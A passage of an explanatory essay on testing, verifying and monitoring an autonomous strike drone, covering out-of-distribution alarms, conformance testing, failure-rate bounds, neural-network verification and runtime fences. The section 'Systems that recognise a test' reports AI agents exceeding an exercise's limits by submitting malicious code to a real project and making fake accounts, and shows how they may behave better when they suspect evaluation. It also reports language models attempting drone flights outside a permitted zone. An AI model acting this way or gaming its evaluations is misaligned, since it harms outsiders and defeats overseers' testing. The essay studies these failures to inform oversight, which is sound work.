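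Engineers have tried to improve detection with larger networks, averages over several networks, and training on sample outliers. Li and colleagues found that as networks get larger, they improve only slowly at detecting unfamiliar pictures that resemble the training data. Training a network to give uncertain predictions on outliers improved detection in most of their tests, but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed. Li and colleagues' criticism is most convincing for networks that learn only a fixed set of labels. Rozumnyi and colleagues' result with the correct names suggests that vision-language models often have the features needed for detection, although somebody still has to supply the names.

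### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong behaviour

Detecting unfamiliar inputs, even perfectly, would not amount to detecting divergence. In the table, the baseline is the drone's written specification, so the drone behaves correctly when it strikes an armoured vehicle and wrongly when it strikes anything else.

| | Correct behaviour | Wrong behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | It strikes a tank in open country in summer, like those in its training pictures | It strikes a lorry of a common type, much like hundreds in its training pictures |
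| **Unfamiliar input** | It strikes a new make of tank in snow, which its engineers never photographed | It strikes the tractor under the tarpaulin |

An OOD detector is meant to separate the rows of this table, while a divergence test has to separate the columns.

Mistakes on familiar inputs are common. The ImageNet network in Zhang and colleagues' comparison mislabelled 23.8% of ordinary test pictures, which came from the categories it had learned.

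Systems also often succeed on unfamiliar inputs. *Incorporating Data Uncertainty in Object Tracking Algorithms* (2021) describes a demonstration for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on a Cessna that Boeing had made autonomous. The engineers trained the plane's detector on pictures of ground vehicles at airports and removed every picture of other aircraft. When another aircraft appeared, the system still detected it and followed it down the runway, as the engineers wanted. An alarm for unfamiliar objects would have correctly flagged the aircraft, even though the system had not failed.

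The clearest evidence comes from *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025), a radar study from US Navy and Air Force laboratories. The researchers trained networks to recognise ten types of vehicle from simulated radar images with heavy added noise. They then applied a nearest-neighbour detector, with its threshold set to flag about 1% of images like those in training.

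Across four networks, the detector flagged 48% to 92% of simulated images without the noise, yet the networks still classified these images well. It flagged only 16% to 32% of real radar images taken from similar angles, and the networks did worse on those. For real images taken from a much steeper angle, the network with the highest share of flagged images, 96%, was also the most accurate of the four. The researchers conclude that out-of-distribution detection cannot replace measuring a model's performance.

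An unfamiliar input is still a reason for caution. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models on 40,000 unfamiliar instances of mostly common categories and found that the models did notably worse than usual. An alarm can therefore be evidence that a mistake is more likely, but how much more likely has to be measured.

### What 565 alarms would prove

Suppose the drone's camera takes 10,000 frames on a flight, and 100 of them show something unfamiliar. The detector flags 5% of familiar frames and 70% of unfamiliar ones, which is an FPR@95 of 30% with familiar pictures as the positive class. That is better than any result Rozumnyi and colleagues achieved on their own new set without supplying the correct names, but far worse than their result for plants.

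| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar frames | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Familiar frames | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 565 | 9,435 | 10,000 |

Of the 565 alarms, 70 are correct, or about 12%. A legal reviewer who learns that the alarm sounded for a frame can therefore raise the estimated chance that the frame was unfamiliar from 1% to about 12%. If no alarm sounded, the estimate falls to about 0.3%. That figure is low mainly because unfamiliar frames were rare to begin with. The detector still missed 30 of them.

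How often an alarm is correct also depends on where the drone flies. If 1,000 of the 10,000 frames were unfamiliar, the same drone and detector would raise 1,150 alarms, of which 700 (61%) would be correct. A reviewer therefore cannot tell how reliable an alarm is by examining the weapon alone.

These figures do not yet measure wrong behaviour. Suppose the recogniser mislabels 2% of familiar frames and 20% of unfamiliar ones. It then makes 198 mistakes on familiar frames and 20 on unfamiliar ones. If alarms and mistakes are unrelated within each group, only about 24 of the 218 mistakes coincide with an alarm, and the other 89% occur without one. About 96% of alarms sound on frames that the recogniser labelled correctly.

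Alarms and mistakes are probably related in practice. A confidence score, for instance, tends to be high when the recogniser is unsure, which is also when the recogniser makes more mistakes. Neighbouring frames also show much the same scene, so the drone might miss the same tractor 30 times in a row rather than miss 30 separate objects. Better assumptions would change the numbers, but an alarm still would not prove divergence. The reviewer would still have to find out what the drone struck and compare that with the specification, and could then decide whether the drone had diverged without using the alarm.

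### Marking the conditions that engineers have tested

Alarms are more useful when counted over many frames than when taken singly. In wholly familiar conditions, this detector should flag about 500 of 10,000 frames. If it flags 3,000 on a rehearsal flight, the landscape, weather or vehicles very probably differ from those the engineers used to set the threshold. The reviewer could then conclude that the drone's test results come from different conditions, and ask for new tests before anyone relies on those results. The reviewer could not conclude that the drone would make mistakes on such a flight, since Rainey and colleagues' networks did well on images most of which set off the alarm.

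Zhang and colleagues repeated their near tests with altered pictures of familiar categories, including blurred photographs and drawings, and counted these as familiar. Most detectors lost more than ten points of AUROC because they tended to flag the altered pictures. This tendency is a fault when the aim is to find new kinds of object, but an advantage when the aim is to mark where testing stopped. If nobody has tested the drone in fog, an alarm in fog is correct, even if the drone would recognise every tank there. A manufacturer has to decide which job its detector is for, because a threshold that suits one may be poor for the other.

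Some unfamiliar conditions can be identified without a detector of this kind. Rainey and colleagues' detector flagged 82% to 96% of the images from the steeper angle, but an instrument that measured the angle could have flagged all of them. Engineers can list the altitudes, camera angles, seasons and hours of daylight that their tests covered, then use a few lines of ordinary code to compare a flight with that list. The detector is then needed only for conditions that no instrument measures, such as unusual camouflage or a new type of farm vehicle. Detectors are weakest on inputs like these, which differ only slightly from familiar ones, so a flight without any flags does not prove that conditions were familiar.

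Used in this way, alarms are relevant to what the commander could foresee, which is already a question under existing law. A commander who knew that rehearsal flights over farmland had set off thousands of alarms could hardly claim that tests in open country had shown the drone to be safe over farmland. Whether an alarm during flight should also stop an attack is a question about the drone's runtime monitor.

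The reviewer would need trustworthy error rates for the detector, but a manufacturer's own figures can be badly inflated. Engineers often fit a detector using sample unfamiliar pictures, then test it on other pictures from the same collection. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, tested such detectors on whole collections not used in the fitting. On one benchmark of small pictures, the AUROC of a detector fitted to the network's features fell from 94.5% to 74.7% when tested this way. A simple score with no fitting reached 80.8%, so the fitting had made the detector worse at detecting inputs from new sources. Tuning a single constant on a separate collection caused no such inflation. If a manufacturer used pictures of tractors to build its detector, a high score on more tractors shows little, and the reviewer should ask how it does on combine harvesters.

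## What testing before use can prove

In a conformance test, a reviewer runs the drone and compares what it does with what its specification requires. A pass is much stronger evidence about the drone's clock than about its recogniser, because engineers can write down what a clock should do in every case.

### Tests derived from a specification

Computer scientists have an exact theory of such tests. Its best-known version is input-output conformance, or ioco, which Jan Tretmans developed in the 1990s. The specification is a diagram of states joined by arrows, and each arrow stands for an input that the system receives or an output that it produces. A trace, written σ, is a sequence of inputs and outputs along the arrows. *Logical characterisations, rule formats and compositionality for input-output conformance simulation* (2024) gives Tretmans's definition of conformity:

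i ioco s if and only if Out(i after σ) ⊆ Out(s after σ), for every trace σ of s

Here s is the specification, i is the system under test, and Out(s after σ) is the set of outputs that the specification allows after the sequence σ. After any sequence in the specification, the system may produce only outputs in that set. A system that never did anything would trivially meet this condition, so silence also counts as an output. *Compositionality, Decompositionality and Refinement in Input/Output Conformance Testing* (2016) explains that the system may stay silent only where the specification permits it.

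Engineers can test the drone's 30-minute limit on a bench in seconds. They feed the software the launch command, then one tick for each minute. After 29 ticks, the clock may output nothing. After the 30th, the only permitted output is "end search", and the clock fails if it outputs nothing.

At each step of every test, testers can send an input that the specification describes, wait for an output and check whether it is permitted, or stop and record a pass. A conforming system never fails such a test. But a diagram with a loop has infinitely many traces, so passing any finite number of tests does not by itself prove conformity. Research such as *A conformance relation and complete test suites for I/O systems* (2019) looks for collections of tests that catch every fault. To keep such a collection finite, testers have to assume something about the inside of the system, typically a limit on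 how many states it has, which is reasonable for a clock.

The code that keeps the drone in its box also fits the theory, because four numbers determine the right response to any position reading. But a bench test supplies those readings, so it will pass a drone that later relies on a false satellite signal. If the specification defines the box by the drone's actual position over the ground, engineers also need flight trials with wind and jamming, though anyone with a map can still tell whether the drone passed.

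The theory also assumes that some diagram of this kind adequately describes the real system, an assumption that *Decomposability in Input Output Conformance Testing* (2013) calls the testing hypothesis. With online learning, the diagram's states would have to include every value the parameters might take, and a test on Monday would start from a different state than a flight on Tuesday.

The recogniser does not meet the theory's first condition, because its target type has no complete specification. Engineers use a labelled test set instead, perhaps 100,000 pictures with the right answer for each. They could treat that list as the specification, but ioco restricts a system only after traces that the specification contains. If the tractor's picture is not on the list, the drone may do anything in response to it and still conform. To draw conclusions about pictures outside the list, engineers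 have to treat it as a sample and use statistics.

### The limit after a clean run

Let p be the chance of a wrongful dive in one trial, where a trial might be one civilian vehicle passing under the camera. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Suppose that all n trials are clean. A large p would have made this very unlikely, and statisticians commonly reject any p that gives a clean run less than a 5% chance. The largest p that remains satisfies

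(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is still about 0.1%. The 95% means that if the true rate were above this limit, a run this long would produce at least one failure at least 95% of the time. Supporting a claim that the rate is at most one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure.

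A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n. One wrongful dive in 3,000 trials gives a limit of 0.16%, and the engineers would need about 4,700 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 0.1%. If they retrain the recogniser to correct the mistake, its parameters change and the count starts again.

Whether the testing is practical depends on what counts as a trial. To show that a system meets a specification of at most one false alarm per 10,000 civilian vehicles, engineers need to test it on about 30,000 such vehicles without a false alarm, and they could take these from recorded film. If a trial is a whole 30-minute flight, 3 million trials take 1.5 million hours. That would take one drone 171 years of flying day and night, or a hundred drones almost two years.

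All this assumes that the trials are independent and that somebody knows the right answer in each one, and both assumptions are easy to break. If each run of 30 consecutive frames shows a single lorry, 3,000 frames contain only about 100 separate scenes, and the limit is nearer 3% than 0.1%. If nobody knows the right answers, failures will be counted as successes.

Above all, the trials have to resemble use. Suppose the drone's only fault is that it always dives at half-covered tractors, and each trial has a one in 100,000 chance of including one. The drone then has a 97% chance of passing 3,000 trials without a mistake. If a commander sends it over farmland at harvest time, where one vehicle in 100 is a half-covered tractor, its error rate will be 1%, ten times the limit. The calculation from the trials holds only where the mix of vehicles is similar. Armies already know this problem from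 munitions that failed more often in war than in tests. An enemy makes it worse by choosing some of the inputs, since it will soon copy any camouflage pattern that fools the drone onto its other vehicles.

### Failure rates too small to measure

In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center applied this reasoning to life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For such software, which includes an airliner's flight controls, a common target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, supporting that figure takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one machine or 34 years for 10,000 machines running continuously.

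Butler and Finelli also examined ways around the problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how the gaps between failures lengthen, and extrapolate. But an extrapolation to one failure in a billion hours is credible only with data from near that rate, which again takes far too long to collect. Another way is to have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 runs and their failures are independent, they fail together only once in 100 million runs. But nobody can confirm that independence without testing at that level, and an earlier experiment had found that separately written programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict.

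Two recognisers that must agree before the drone dives would have the same weakness. If the engineers trained both on pictures from open country, neither has been trained on pictures of tarpaulins.

Butler and Finelli's argument does not rule out testing for modest targets. A state that would accept one wrongful strike per 10,000 civilian vehicles can test for that rate if its trials are realistic. But a drone that is literally "incapable of diverging" has a p of exactly zero, which is stricter than anything aviation authorities require of an airliner. Their argument is also about testing software from the outside, and engineers who can see the parameters may be able to prove something about them.

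### Proofs about neural networks

In neural-network verification, engineers specify a set of inputs and a condition on the output. A program then tries either to prove that the condition holds for every input in the set or to find one that breaks it. The set usually consists of everything close to one known picture. For a photograph x of a tractor, the claim might be

f(x + δ; θ) < 0.9, for every δ with all its entries between −ε and +ε

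An attacker searches this same range for one δ that fools the recogniser, and the verifier tries to prove that there is none.

The leading programs do this by passing ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If a neuron computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The program repeats this layer by layer until it has a range for the final score. If the top of that range is below 0.9, no picture in the set can start a dive. The ranges are often too wide to be conclusive, because they allow for combinations of values that cannot occur together. The program then splits the problem into cases and calculates tighter ranges for each. The number of cases can grow enormously, and many attempts run out of time.

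Researchers compare these programs in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives results for seven programs on 25 groups of problems. The table shows the results of the winner, α,β-CROWN, on four of these groups. A problem counts as settled if the program proved the claim or found a counterexample.

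| Network | Parameters | What the program had to settle | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | Ten rules about ranges of flight situations | 186 of 186 |
| Recognition of small pictures in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Behaviour near given pictures | 129 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers, a newer design | 68,000 to 76,000 | Behaviour when each number shifts by up to 1/255 | 125 of 200 |
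| VGG-16, an older recogniser for large photographs | 138 million | Behaviour when anything from one pixel to the whole picture changes | 18 of 18 |

Size alone does not determine how hard a proof is. The transformers were tiny but harder to verify than a network about 2,000 times larger, partly because their designers had removed the problems that were easy to settle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists problems with the 100-class pictures that no program has yet settled. These methods may be able to prove some claims about a recogniser small enough to fly on a drone, but language models with many billions of parameters are far beyond their reach.

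The verifiers make mistakes too. After allowing for tiny rounding differences between computers, the organisers counted 17 answers from the second-placed program that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, 20 from another program, and none from the winner. Because of rounding, the same input can break a rule on one machine and satisfy it on another. A proof about the recogniser in the laboratory may therefore fail by a tiny margin on the drone's own chip.

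A bigger limitation is that each proof covers only small changes to a particular input. One group of problems in the competition concerned a robot's camera moving by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre, and a drone's camera moves more than that whenever the wind blows. A proof for one tractor photograph, with ε at 4/255, covers more pictures than anyone could test, but they all look like that photograph. The proof does not apply to the same tractor seen from the other side, or to a tractor that nobody photographed.

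The aircraft network has only five inputs, which describe the aircraft's situation, so people could write rules for whole ranges of situations and the verification program could check every situation in those ranges. The program found violations in 47 of the 186 problems and proved that the rules held in the other 139. Verification removes the need to sample, but engineers still need a written specification, which they lack for the drone's target type.

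The engineers could try to prove more about the drone's movement, such as that it stays in its box in any wind up to 15 metres a second. Sasaki (2026) reports on a companion competition, ARCH-COMP, in which programs analyse a whole moving system with a neural network in it, whereas VNN-COMP concentrates on the network alone. A proof about the drone's movement would be only as good as the engineers' model of the drone and the wind.

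### Systems that recognise a test

The 3/n rule requires p to be the same in trials and in use. A frozen image recogniser gives the same picture the same score everywhere, so testing it does not in itself change p. An agent built on a language model can detect a test from the instructions, files and web pages it reads, and may then behave differently than it would in use.

In November 2025, UK AISI found no sabotage of research by three Anthropic models, but cautioned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. In April 2026, it asked readers to treat its newer results cautiously, partly because models were increasingly aware of being evaluated. Those newer tests placed models in the middle of sabotage, and Claude Mythos Preview continued it 7% of the time, while Opus 4.7 never did.

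The institute's most detailed evidence followed an accident in July 2026. The institute had set Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access, and the model submitted malicious code to a real developer's project and created fake accounts to press for its approval. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempt did no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs.

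In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common such attacks were. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 in none. However, Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that the exercise might be a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. The researchers therefore could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or better at recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right.

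The researchers counted how often models suspected they were being tested by reading the models' written reasoning. This count is unreliable, because models may not write down every suspicion. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 does not always state that it is aware of being evaluated.

Suspicion can also make a model behave worse in a test than it would in real use. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might have been more careful if it had believed that real people were involved. GPT-5.5 had a clean record, but when it held back, its reasoning was mainly about practical obstacles, so it might do worse where an attack is easier.

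Asking a model what it would do cannot replace testing it. In another experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues restarted Mythos 5 from a summary of its work just before the attack, after adding facts showing that the developer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four added facts, the model usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Even with 16, it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three runs out of 25.

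These results come from hacking exercises with language-model agents, so they don't show how a tank recogniser behaves. They would matter for a weapon that used such an agent to plan its route or choose among targets. That weapon could fail at one rate in trials and another in war, and running more trials would not reveal the wartime rate. More realistic tests would help, but a more capable model may also be better at detecting that it is being tested.

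Handwritten software can also be designed to cheat a test. Volkswagen's diesel engines ran code that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. A manufacturer could hide similar code in a drone, so even for simple systems the reviewer has to inspect the software or trust whoever wrote it.

### One failure against any number of passes

The engineers showed that the drone can break its specification when they put the tractor's picture through the recogniser on a bench and got 0.94 again. One run was enough, and anyone with the picture and the parameters can repeat it. No number of successful tests can prove that the drone cannot break its specification, because the 3/n limit on the failure rate falls with each test but never reaches zero.

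Some simple parts are exceptions. For example, engineers can prove that a clock program stops the search at the 30th tick, assuming the hardware works.

The imbalance disappears if the specification sets an error rate. A single mistake may fall within that rate, so proving a breach takes statistics, just as proving compliance does. If the limit is one false alarm per 10,000 civilian vehicles, the reviewer would need to see about four false alarms in a trial with 10,000 such vehicles to conclude with the usual 95% confidence that the drone was exceeding the limit.

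Under a rule that forbids any capability to diverge, the result depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. A state that must show its drone cannot diverge will fail, however good the drone is. If an accuser must instead show that the drone can diverge, one picture that it misclassifies is enough, though the accuser first needs access to the drone or its parameters. The rule therefore treats a recogniser that is wrong about one vehicle in ten million the same as one that is wrong about one in ten, because both can make a mistake and no amount of testing could have proved otherwise.

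## What monitoring during operation can prevent

A runtime monitor checks a system while it operates and can raise an alarm or stop it. A state that cannot prove that its drone is incapable of leaving its permitted area may still be able to use a monitor to turn the drone back at the boundary. Monitors can enforce limits on place and time quite well, but they are much less effective at controlling the choice of target.

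### A rule that software can check in flight

Runtime verification is the branch of computer science that checks a running system against a written rule. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) describes its basic parts. The rule, or property, is written in a formal language, so it has one exact meaning. The running system produces a trace, as in conformance testing. A monitor reads the trace one event at a time and gives a verdict after each event.

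For the drone, each event could have a time stamp and record whether three statements are true: *launch* (the drone is taking off), *inside* (it is within its permitted area) and *active* (it is searching or attacking). Temporal logic adds operators for time, so that "always inside the box, never active after 30 minutes" becomes

G( inside ∧ ( P_(30,∞) launch → ¬active ) )

G means "at every event", P_(30,∞) means "more than 30 minutes ago", and ∧, → and ¬ mean "and", "if ... then" and "not". So at every event, the drone must be inside, and if it took off more than 30 minutes ago, it must not be active.

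In mid-flight the trace is incomplete, so a monitor can't always answer yes or no. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, explain the usual solution, which has three verdicts and considers every way the trace could continue. The verdict is "true" if the rule holds in all continuations, "false" if it holds in none, and "?" if it holds in some but not others. For the drone that strayed over the eastern fields, a few of the monitor's readings might look like this:

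| Minutes since launch | Inside | Active | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | yes | ? |
| 11 | yes | yes | ? |
| 22 | no | yes | false |
| 27 | yes | yes | false |
| 31 | yes | no | false |

The verdict becomes false at minute 22 and stays false after the drone returns, because no later event can undo the excursion. The timing part of the rule cannot be violated before minute 30, whatever the drone does. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025) examines waits of this kind, during which a monitor can only output "?".

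The rule applies only at recorded events. If the drone flew at 30 metres a second and logged its position once a minute, it could fly almost 900 metres out of the box and back between two entries without breaking the rule as written. A real monitor would therefore read the position many times a second. The program is otherwise simple, since it only has to store the launch time and compare each new position with four coordinates.

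### Which breaches show up in a trace

When a system breaks a "never" rule, a finite trace shows the breach as soon as it happens. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties. A finite trace can confirm the rule "the drone eventually lands" but can't refute it, because a drone still in the air might land later. Adding a deadline makes the rule refutable, since a drone still flying after 45 minutes has broken a rule to land within 45. Bollig also gives rules that no finite trace can confirm or refute, such as one requiring the drone to keep reporting its position forever.

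While the drone is flying, the best possible result for a "never" rule is that no breach has occurred yet. The verdict can become "true" only once a later breach is impossible, for instance when the drone has landed and shut down for good.

All this assumes that the monitor has a reading for every statement in the rule. Suppose the engineers add a rule about targets:

G( strike → armoured )

A monitor that uses the recogniser's score to decide whether a target is "armoured" would pass the tractor strike and every other strike, because the same score starts the dive. If "armoured" refers to the actual object on the ground, the monitor has no measurement of it.

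Bollig analyses hidden faults of this sort. In one example, a faulty run and a healthy run produce the same observations, so no observer can tell them apart. The monitor is in this position when a half-covered tractor and a half-covered tank produce the same picture. In another example, every fault eventually leads to a visible event, but the delay can be of any length. That event may be an inspection of the wreckage, which helps an investigator but comes too late to prevent harm to the farmer.

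Adding a radar or a heat camera could separate some tractors from tanks, but software would have to classify its readings as "armoured" or "not armoured", which usually requires another learned recogniser. An OOD alarm could also prevent a dive, with the error rates already described.

The condition "the target was a lawful one" is even harder to monitor. The troop carrier that the enemy had handed to its medics looked like any other, and proportionality depends on the military advantage a commander expected, which no sensor measures. More generally, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that engineers cannot turn every property into a monitor, because some depend on hidden physical states, future behaviour or information unavailable during operation.

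A partial monitor may still be worth having. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) discusses "weak monitorability", which is meant for properties that fail the stricter definitions but are still useful to monitor. If the drone's map marks a hospital, a monitor can detect a dive towards it and return "false" without recognising anything. For most dives, it would have to return "?".

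### Handing control to a simpler program

A check that a drone is inside its box fails only after the drone has left. Run-time assurance is a way to act earlier. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a primary controller, which may be a person or a neural network, and a simpler mechanism between that controller and the machine. The mechanism normally passes the primary controller's commands through unchanged. If a command would put the machine in a position from which it could no longer stay safe, the mechanism changes the command or switches to a backup controller.

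In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fainted in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system, which the air force had fitted less than two years earlier, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The mechanism has to distinguish being within the limits from being able to stay within them. In Hobbs and colleagues' example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything, but it is going to. A fixed-wing drone can't brake to a halt, so it has to turn, and in a level turn at speed V and bank angle b its radius is V²/(g tan b), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Let τ be the delay between a position reading and the drone's response, and e the possible error in the reading. In still air, a drone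 flying straight at the limit must begin its turn at a distance of at least

d = Vτ + V²/(g tan b) + e

With a speed of 30 metres a second, a bank of 45 degrees, a delay of 1.5 seconds and an error of 20 metres, d is about 157 metres. A tailwind of 15 metres a second raises d to about 263 metres, because the drone covers more ground during the delay and drifts throughout the turn. If engineers set the margin for still air, the drone will cross the line on a windy day even though its monitor works as designed.

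Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a system of this type on a modified F-16. It repeatedly calculated whether the aircraft could still make a level 180-degree turn without breaking a limit, and used the remaining margin h to mix the pilot's command with the backup's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how early the system intervenes. Far from any limit, λ is nearly 0 and the pilot flies normally, but when h reaches 0, λ is 1 and the backup has full control.

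The team flew 14 test scenarios in five flights in September 2024, with pilots deliberately trying to break the limits. The aircraft never crossed its virtual fence and stayed between the altitude limits, which in one test were 18,700 and 22,700 feet. It did exceed the 4 g load limit by fractions of a g, because the real control surfaces responded in a more complicated way than the team's simplified model assumed. The model also left out wind. The mathematical guarantee applies to the model, so how well it protects the aircraft depends on how closely the model matches the aircraft's real behaviour.

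Engineers sometimes lack a good model of the system they are monitoring. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses simulated flights to calibrate an alarm for test flights of aircraft whose behaviour is only partly known. The alarm warns the pilot of a future safety violation. It needs no simulation during the flight, but its assurance is statistical.

The supervised controller on the F-16 was a human pilot. In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) supervised language models. They asked 11 models to fly a simulated drone to a point 50 kilometres away, far outside its permitted zone, and tested each model five times on each of two kinds of autopilot software. The models declined in 48 of the 110 trials. In the other 62 they attempted the flight, and an independent fence blocked every attempt.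 The safety checks on a command typically took 0.12 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to produce its next command.

Ramos Silva and Burke wrote these tests for their own system. The fence blocked all 62 attempts, but by the 3/n rule this supports only an upper limit of about 5% on its failure rate. Engineers can get better evidence by reading the code, because the fence merely compares coordinates with a boundary. But it blocks commands before they reach the aircraft, so by itself it would not stop a drone that the wind carries over the boundary.

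Supervision can also help a learned controller complete its task. *Aero-VPA* (2026) reports that a small drone with a learned controller completed one mission in 7 of 36 attempts without a safety shield and 20 of 36 with it, though it still failed almost half the time with the shield.

### When the monitor or its fallback fails

A monitor can be wrong about where the drone is. If an enemy falsifies the satellite signal from which the monitor computes *inside*, the verdict stays at "?" while the drone searches somebody else's fields. The monitor needs a separate source, such as motion sensors or a camera that matches the ground to a map, and should treat the position as unknown when the sources disagree. When information about the aircraft is missing or out of date, Ramos Silva and Burke's server rejects commands to take off, navigate or start a mission, but still accepts commands to land,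 hold or return. That is sensible for a survey drone that has lost its data, but if the position has been falsified, "return" could lead the drone further away.

Monitors also contain ordinary mistakes. Ramos Silva and Burke found that, on five occasions, confusion between ways of measuring altitude had turned "20 metres above home" into a command to fly underground. They added their own fence partly because the autopilot's built-in one gives no protection or warning if somebody has switched it off.

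Radio links fail too, and in war an enemy will try to jam them. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) describes a project with the aircraft maker Volocopter that ended with a test flight in which a monitor reported to the remote pilot's ground station. Jamming would cut off such reports, so a weapon needs both its monitor and its backup controller on board.

It is harder to decide what the weapon should do when it loses its link. In one of Ramos Silva and Burke's simulated missions, which lasted 37.8 minutes, the drone continued through a four-minute loss of the program commanding it. That is a success for a survey, but a weapon that did the same would keep searching while nobody could call off an attack that had become unlawful. If the weapon instead abandons its mission whenever it loses contact, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer. Many armies would resist that fallback, because they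 want autonomous weapons partly for their ability to work without a link.

The fallback is also less obvious for a weapon than for other aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues' examples are a vehicle that stops in a safe place and a fixed-wing aircraft that circles. The drone can circle inside its box, but only until its fuel or battery runs out. If it lands, whoever finds it has to deal with the explosives it carries. Flying home may take it over friendly troops, and blowing up in the air scatters fragments over whatever is below. The least bad plan is probably to disarm the warhead and then crash inside the box, at a spot the commander chose before launch.

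Even that plan fails late in a dive. Below some height the drone can't pull out, and disarming the warhead makes the impact less destructive but not harmless. The 30-minute limit raises the same problem, because a drone that starts a dive two seconds before the limit will still be attacking when the limit passes. The monitor therefore has to forbid new dives somewhat earlier.

A limit can even block the fallback. One of the language models looked up a hospital and flew its simulated drone there, as its task required, then set up a new fence around the hospital. The server enforced the fence by refusing every command that would have brought the drone home.

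### The component or the whole system

Suppose the engineers replace the drone's handwritten navigation with a learned planner and put a simple verified fence between the planner and the controls. The planner may still propose a route over the eastern fields, but the drone will not fly it. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a set of slides on a neural network that steers an aircraft on the ground, acknowledges that the learned component "may still contain surprises" and describes a surrounding design meant to stop them from affecting safety. A lawyer applying the divergence rule would have to decide whether "system" means the planner, which can diverge, or the drone, which cannot within the limits of its sensors and fence.

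The case for judging the whole drone starts with the fact that a planner's rejected proposal harms nobody. The student pilot in the F-16 could faint, and the sensible response was to fit a recovery system rather than ban pilots. Aviation has moved the same way with software, where ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) offers run-time assurance as an alternative to proving a complex function safe at the design stage. Hobbs and colleagues note the practical advantage that engineers need not verify the mechanism again each time they change the primary controller, so retraining the planner would not invalidate the proof about the fence.

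Judging components separately can also miss real failures. Zheng and colleagues warn that a model's good benchmark results do not show that the system around it behaves correctly. In the altitude mistakes, for example, each part of a system can use a reasonable definition of height, and the combination can still send the aircraft into the ground.

On the other side, a bad component makes even a good monitor less effective. Let a be the chance that the planner tries to leave the box on a given flight, and m the chance that the monitor fails to stop such an attempt. If each flight has at most one attempt, the chance that the drone leaves is

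a × m

Ramos Silva and Burke's request invited the models to leave, and the models tried to in 62 of 110 trials. With a monitor that missed one attempt in 1,000, a planner that tried that often would get out about once in 1,800 flights, while one that tried once in 10,000 flights would get out once in ten million. But m may also be highest when the planner goes wrong, because one false satellite signal can mislead both the planner and the monitor. Hobbs and colleagues say that run-time assurance does not replace having some confidence in the primary controller.

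A supporter of the component test could add that monitors are easy to remove. A state could show inspectors a drone with a fence and switch the fence off before a war. This weakness applies to any rule about software, since the state could just as easily load a learned planner into a drone that had none when inspected.

For the box and the clock, it is better to judge the whole system. The test is whether the drone stays within limits that a person set, no matter who wrote the planner, and a monitor can enforce those limits. The same design would help with the negotiators' measure against weapons that change their own mission parameters, if the engineers store those parameters where the learned component cannot alter them.

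The drone as a whole mistakes tractors for tanks about as often as its recogniser does, because the recogniser's score starts the dive and no simpler program can check whether that score is right. A monitor can reduce strikes on tractors only indirectly, by keeping the drone away from farmland.

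## How earlier weapons treaties defined forbidden weapons in measurable terms

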